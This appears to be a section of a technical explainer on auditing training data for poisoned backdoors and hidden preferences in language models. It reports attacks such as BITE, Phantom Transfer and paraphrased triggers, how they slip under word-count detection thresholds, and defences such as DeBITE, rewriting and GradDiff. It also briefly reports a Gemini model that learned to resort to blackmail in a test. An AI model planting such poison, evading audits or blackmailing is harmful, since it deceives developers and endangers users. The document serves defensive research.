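The test does better when the poisoned outputs are visible. In the bird-name experiment, an auditor could label each answer by whether the name is still in use. In the poisoned file alone, every answer is an old name and the z-score of "Michael" is again zero. In the mixture with 20,000 clean examples, all 600 answers to Michael are old names and none of the others are. The base rate is then k/(k + n_c), where n_c is the number of clean examples. Putting this into the formula with m = 0 gives

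z = √n_c

which is about 141. The clean examples that strengthen the backdoor also make it easier to find, as long as the auditor has thought of the right label.

Clarke and colleagues warn that nobody can always tell whether part of a training set is harmless without knowing what else the model will train on. The counts should therefore cover the final mixture, and the auditor should repeat them if the developer later adds data, even clean data. An auditor who can see only one supplier's file can still run the test if the developer provides the base rate for the whole mixture. For the bird names, that rate is 2.9%. Using it instead of the file's own rate of 100% raises the z-score of "Michael" from zero to the same 141.

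## Paraphrase: when no single token carries the trigger

"Michael" is easy to count because the name is the same in every poisoned example. If the trigger is an idea, a sentence pattern or a style, its wording changes from one example to the next, so there may be no single token that occurs often enough to stand out.

Researchers use "paraphrase" to describe both an attack and a defense. An attacker can paraphrase examples to vary the trigger's wording or to give every sentence the same structure, which makes the trigger harder to find by counting tokens. A defender can paraphrase the whole training set, hoping that the new wording will destroy whatever the attacker planted without the defender having to find it.

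### From a fixed word to no wording at all

The table orders triggers by how far they are from something an auditor can count.

| Trigger | Example | What the auditor could count |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed word | "mb" | The word itself |
| Varied phrase | Any request for a refund | Words that the phrases share, or all the phrases as one group |
| Sentence structure | An opening clause with "when" or "if" | Parts of the parse tree, and a few shared words |
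| Style | Biblical English | Typical words, or a style tag for each example |
| Many ordinary words | "just", "really", "film" | Each word, although its link to the label is weak |
| Hidden preference | None that a reader can see | Nothing obvious |

A trigger phrase with varied wording is harder to detect when its versions share fewer words. "I want a refund" and "please refund me" both add to the count for "refund", so the auditor can detect them as easily as a fixed word. "Give me my money back" adds nothing to that count. A language model has already learned that these requests mean much the same thing, so it may respond to them as one trigger even though the audit counts their words separately.

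### How ten wordings weaken one association

Suppose an attacker plants 200 reviews, all labelled negative, in a collection where half of all reviews are negative. A trigger word's z-score depends on whether the trigger has one wording or ten, and on how many clean reviews use the same word.

| What the auditor counts | Poisoned reviews | Clean reviews | Share negative | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
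| A single wording | 200 | 0 | 100% | 14.1 |
| One of ten wordings | 20 | 0 | 100% | 4.5 |
| One of ten wordings, also common in clean reviews | 20 | 180 | 55% | 1.4 |
| All ten common wordings as one group | 200 | 1,800 | 55% | 4.5 |

Splitting the association evenly over ten wordings divides the z-score by √10, or about 3.2, which puts each wording just below the cut-off of 4.96 for a vocabulary of 28,000. The exact test doesn't flag them either, because it requires 22 reviews and each wording has only 20. Once the wordings also appear in clean reviews, each one looks like an ordinary word.

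Grouping the wordings multiplies the z-score by √10 again. The group in the last row would still fall below the cut-off for 28,000 tests, but an auditor who tests groups has fewer tests to correct for. With 1,000 groups, the cut-off is about 4.3, which this group's z-score exceeds.

A rare target output also makes up for much of the loss. If only 1% of the outputs had the label, each wording in the third row would have a z-score of about 14, even without grouping. Varied wording is therefore a problem mainly when the attacker wants an output that is already common, such as a negative review.

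### DeBITE and triggers made of many ordinary words

In 2022, Gupta and colleagues published BITE, a clean-label attack with no single trigger word, and DeBITE, a defence against it. BITE strengthens the link between one label and many everyday words, so each word pushes the model a little towards that label.

They first tested it on a small version of the film-review dataset SST-2, with 6,920 training reviews. With 1% of the reviews (about 69) poisoned, the attack succeeded 62.8% of the time on BERT. A sentence-structure trigger succeeded 30.9% of the time and a Biblical-style trigger 17.0%. The sentence-structure attack was much more successful in the experiments by He and colleagues, but those attackers could change labels and poisoned up to 20% of the data.

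BITE succeeds partly because the attacker knows how often each word occurs with each label in the rest of the dataset. An attacker who knew only the examples they contributed succeeded 32.3% of the time. Keeping a dataset private may therefore help its owner a little, though a public dataset for the same task could give an attacker similar information.

DeBITE deletes every word whose z-score is above 3 for any label. This cut-off is loose because, with balanced labels, a word can cross it after only ten occurrences, and about one unrelated word in 740 will cross it by chance for a given label. Gupta and colleagues chose the cut-off based on how much accuracy they were willing to lose.

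They compared DeBITE with five other defences after poisoning 5% of SST-2, or about 346 reviews. The table gives attack success rates, except in the last column, which gives the model's accuracy on clean reviews before and after DeBITE.

| Trigger | No defence | Best of the other five | DeBITE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biblical style | 31.5% | 26.7% | 27.9% | 91.6% → 90.6% |
| Sentence structure | 49.9% | 47.8% | 33.9% | 91.2% → 90.4% |
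| Many ordinary words | 66.2% | 60.3% | 56.7% | 91.7% → 90.8% |

DeBITE filters words, yet it does better against a sentence structure than against an attack made entirely of words. This is probably because deleting shared opening words such as "when" and "if" removes much of the structure's pattern. When the association is spread over many words, DeBITE deletes the ones above the cut-off, but the small effects of those just below it still add up. A lower cut-off would catch more of them but also delete more words like "great", which a sentiment model needs.

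DeBITE lowered accuracy by 0.8 to 1.0 percentage points. That is tolerable for film reviews, but DeBITE reduced the success rate of the attack it was designed for by less than ten points. Gupta and colleagues themselves call for better defences.

CUBE, which searches for examples with unusual representations inside the model, did no better and left the success rates of all three attacks unchanged. Gupta and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples have unusual representations only when their labels are wrong.

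Having people relabel a sample might catch some attacks that the counts miss, such as the structure attack. When human reviewers scored how well each attack's altered reviews still fitted their labels, the structure attack scored lowest, at 0.62, compared with 0.78 for BITE and 0.80 for the Biblical style.

These results all come from classifiers trained on short texts, with fewer than 8,000 training examples in each dataset. In a larger dataset, dilution would lower the z-scores of everyday words, but dilution would probably weaken the attack too.

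### A preference with no visible wording

DeBITE deletes suspicious words, but poisoned data may not contain any obvious ones. *Phantom Transfer* tested data that trains a model to prefer Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The examples look like short, sensible answers to ordinary requests. In one, the request is to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, and the answer is "59°". Yet a model trained on enough of them starts to name the preferred person, religion or country when someone asks for its favourite.

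The researchers ran the word-frequency test that had found every "BadMagick" example. Every example in these datasets was poisoned, so the share of examples flagged is the test's detection rate.

| Hidden preference | Reference: ordinary instructions | Reference: clean version of the same dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| Reagan | 4.3% | 4.4% |
| Stalin | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| United Kingdom | 5.1% | 5.4% |

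The test that used ordinary instructions as its reference missed about 95% of the poison and flagged little more than the 3.6% of examples it flagged on clean data. Much of what it flagged was code, including a loop that prints "Hello World" ten times, because code formatting was more common in these answers than in the reference.

A language-model judge that was told the preference and how the attack worked flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A judge without this information flagged at most 1.2% of them, but 7.8% of the clean examples.

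Testing tokens against a label would fail for the more basic reason that the preference has no trigger to find and there are no unusual answers to label. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) similarly concludes that standard audits of the input would miss the signal in subliminal learning in general.

The researchers also tried cleaning the data without identifying the poison. They had another language model rewrite every answer, then trained GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 Mini on the result. For comparison, they trained the same models after removing a random 10% of the examples, and again after removing everything the word-frequency test flagged with the clean dataset as its reference. The table shows how often each model named the target in answer to 50 questions about its favourites.

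| Preference | Model | Random removal | Word filter | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 | 64% | 80% | 44% |
| Reagan | GPT-4.1 | 80% | 88% | 60% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 | 33% | 20% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 | 50% | 52% | 44% |
| Catholicism | GPT-4.1 Mini | 66% | 68% | 32% |
| Reagan | GPT-4.1 Mini | 78% | 84% | 24% |
| Stalin | GPT-4.1 Mini | 59% | 57% | 22% |
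| United Kingdom | GPT-4.1 Mini | 36% | 34% | 52% |

With 50 questions, each figure has a standard error of up to seven points, so small differences mean nothing, and even the rise from 36% to 52% in the last row could be chance. The averages are clearer, with the models naming the target 58% of the time after random removal, 60% after the word filter and 36% after rewriting. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

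Rewriting cut the average by more than a third, so *Phantom Transfer* seems too harsh in calling the reduction marginal. But a developer could not rely on rewriting, because GPT-4.1 still named Reagan in 60% of its answers after another model had reworded everything it trained on.

In another experiment, models favoured Catholicism more often when the question mentioned Reagan. This is a true backdoor, and its trigger is a plain word once the model is in use. But the training data never referred openly to Reagan or Catholicism, so the auditor had no such word to count. This backdoor also survived rewriting and the well-informed judge.

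In the simpler case, where models had a general preference for Reagan, the researchers questioned the trained models directly. A judge decided that something was off in 100% of the evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. The same questions were much less effective on the backdoored models.

### Counting features richer than single words

An auditor can compute the z-score for any feature that an example either has or lacks, not just for tokens, if a tool can reliably detect that feature.

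The simplest extension is to test pairs of words, which need not be adjacent. Suppose two common words each occur in 1,000 examples, and the labels are balanced except in the 60 examples that contain both words, which are all poisoned with the same label. Each word alone has a z-score of about 1.9. The pair has a z-score of 7.7, which is above the cut-off of about 6.6 for testing all 392 million unordered pairs in a vocabulary of 28,000. Counting pairs takes much more memory than counting single words, and it doesn't help when the trigger's wording varies.

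To test sentence structures, the auditor can count parse features, as He and colleagues did. This requires a parser that works on the text in question. Parsers trained on edited prose are likely to make more mistakes on chat messages, and they are of little use for code or for languages with little annotated text.

To test whether a style is the trigger, the auditor has to derive a label from each prompt. A language model could tag prompts as "archaic", "legal" or "childlike", and the auditor could then test the tags against the outputs in the same way as words. A mediocre tagger may be enough, for the same reason that a mediocre judge of outputs can be. However, someone has to think of the right tag.

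Grouping examples by meaning avoids that guess. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and a clustering program uses those numbers to sort the texts into groups. All ten ways of asking for a refund might end up in one group, which the auditor would test against the label. The auditor has to choose how many groups there are. If there are too few, the program puts the refund requests in a large group of complaints, and if there are too many, it splits them up.

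*Phantom Transfer* tried four methods that look for suspicious groups or outliers among such embeddings, and none stopped the attack. GPT-4.1 Mini still named Catholicism in 50% to 72% of its answers, Reagan in 64% to 82%, Stalin in 49% to 76% and the United Kingdom in 30% to 36%.

These results provide little evidence about whether grouping examples helps with counting. The methods separate unusual examples from a normal majority, but here every example was poisoned. They also didn't test the groups against an output label, and that comparison is the evidence a count relies on. The results do show that the hidden preference doesn't make a few examples stand out by their meaning.

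Even a classifier with the unrealistic advantage of training on known examples from the clean dataset and all four poisoned ones identified the right dataset for only about 30% of new examples, compared with 20% for guessing. After the classifier removed everything it considered poisoned, GPT-4.1 Mini no longer named Stalin at all, but it still named Catholicism 34% of the time, Reagan 56% and the United Kingdom 36%. Each example apparently provides very weak evidence, so a successful method would have to combine evidence from many examples.

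### Comparing gradients

In *GhostBusters* (November 2026), Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda used the poisoned and clean datasets from *Phantom Transfer* to look for a method that does this. Their method, GradDiff, compares gradients and can be used without knowing what the hidden preference is.

The detailed results come from Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post. The experiments used 4,000 poisoned responses, each with a clean counterpart. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model both produced the responses and was trained on them. GradDiff reported the differences as themes, which for the four preferences were British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history. A rival method that compared the model's internal activity instead of its gradients gave themes less clearly connected to the targets.

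So the preference left traces in the data, but they were too thinly spread for a word-by-word test to detect. For instance, one answer in the United Kingdom dataset recommends "bin liners" for a party, and the rewriting model changed this to "trash bags".

With a theme like "British spelling", the auditor could return to counting. Suppose 50 British words each occur in six of 10,000 suspect responses and two of 10,000 clean ones, and no response contains more than one of them. A two-proportion test gives each word a z-score of 1.4. If the auditor counts all 50 as one feature, it occurs in 300 suspect responses and 100 clean ones, and the z-score is 10. The real traces may be weaker, but grouping would help by a similar amount.

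Unlike a count, GradDiff requires a model whose gradients the auditor can compute and a clean twin for every suspect response. The twins are harder to get. Someone who buys a dataset could have a trusted model answer the same prompts, but the two sets of answers would also differ in all the ways the two models normally differ, which might hide the preference.

Rosser and colleagues also tested ways of removing a preference once the auditor knows what it is. Without any removal, the model mentioned the target 63% of the time. They then replaced 1% of the poisoned responses with their clean twins, choosing which to replace in four ways:

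| How they chose the 1% | Mention rate afterwards |
|---|---|
| At random | 61% |
| Language-model judge | 54% |
| MAGIC, which estimates each example's effect on the trained model | 37% |
| SwapMagic, their new method | 31% |

According to Barlark, replacing responses generally worked better than deleting them. Random replacement also helped, so part of the benefit came from adding clean data.

Google DeepMind's *why do naive sft filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026) reports an even bigger gap between replacing and deleting, in traits that nobody had planted. The company's interpretability researchers trained a Gemini model on 10,000 prompts with answers written by another Gemini model. The trained model inherited two unwanted behaviors: it sometimes expressed doubt that the year was 2026, and it sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test.

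The team then picked out the 734 prompts for which an answer mentioned a date. When they replaced the Gemini answers to those prompts with answers from other models, the trained model stopped doubting the year. Deleting the prompts instead changed almost nothing. They saw the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that involved role-play. They suspect that after deletion the model still learns the habit from milder examples elsewhere in the data, but they haven't established the cause.

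Deleting the examples an audit flags works for a backdoor with a rare trigger, because no other examples link that trigger to the unusual output. If a trait is spread across a whole dataset, the auditor may have to replace the answers with ones from a different source, which takes far more work than deleting rows.

The methods in *GhostBusters* are far from routine use. Barlark reports that they were slow and expensive to run and may be hard to apply to the largest models. *GhostBusters* also describes its test as unrealistically favourable, because the effects of small changes to the training data were unusually easy to estimate. The first results in more realistic settings were negative, and the authors did not get to refine the methods further.
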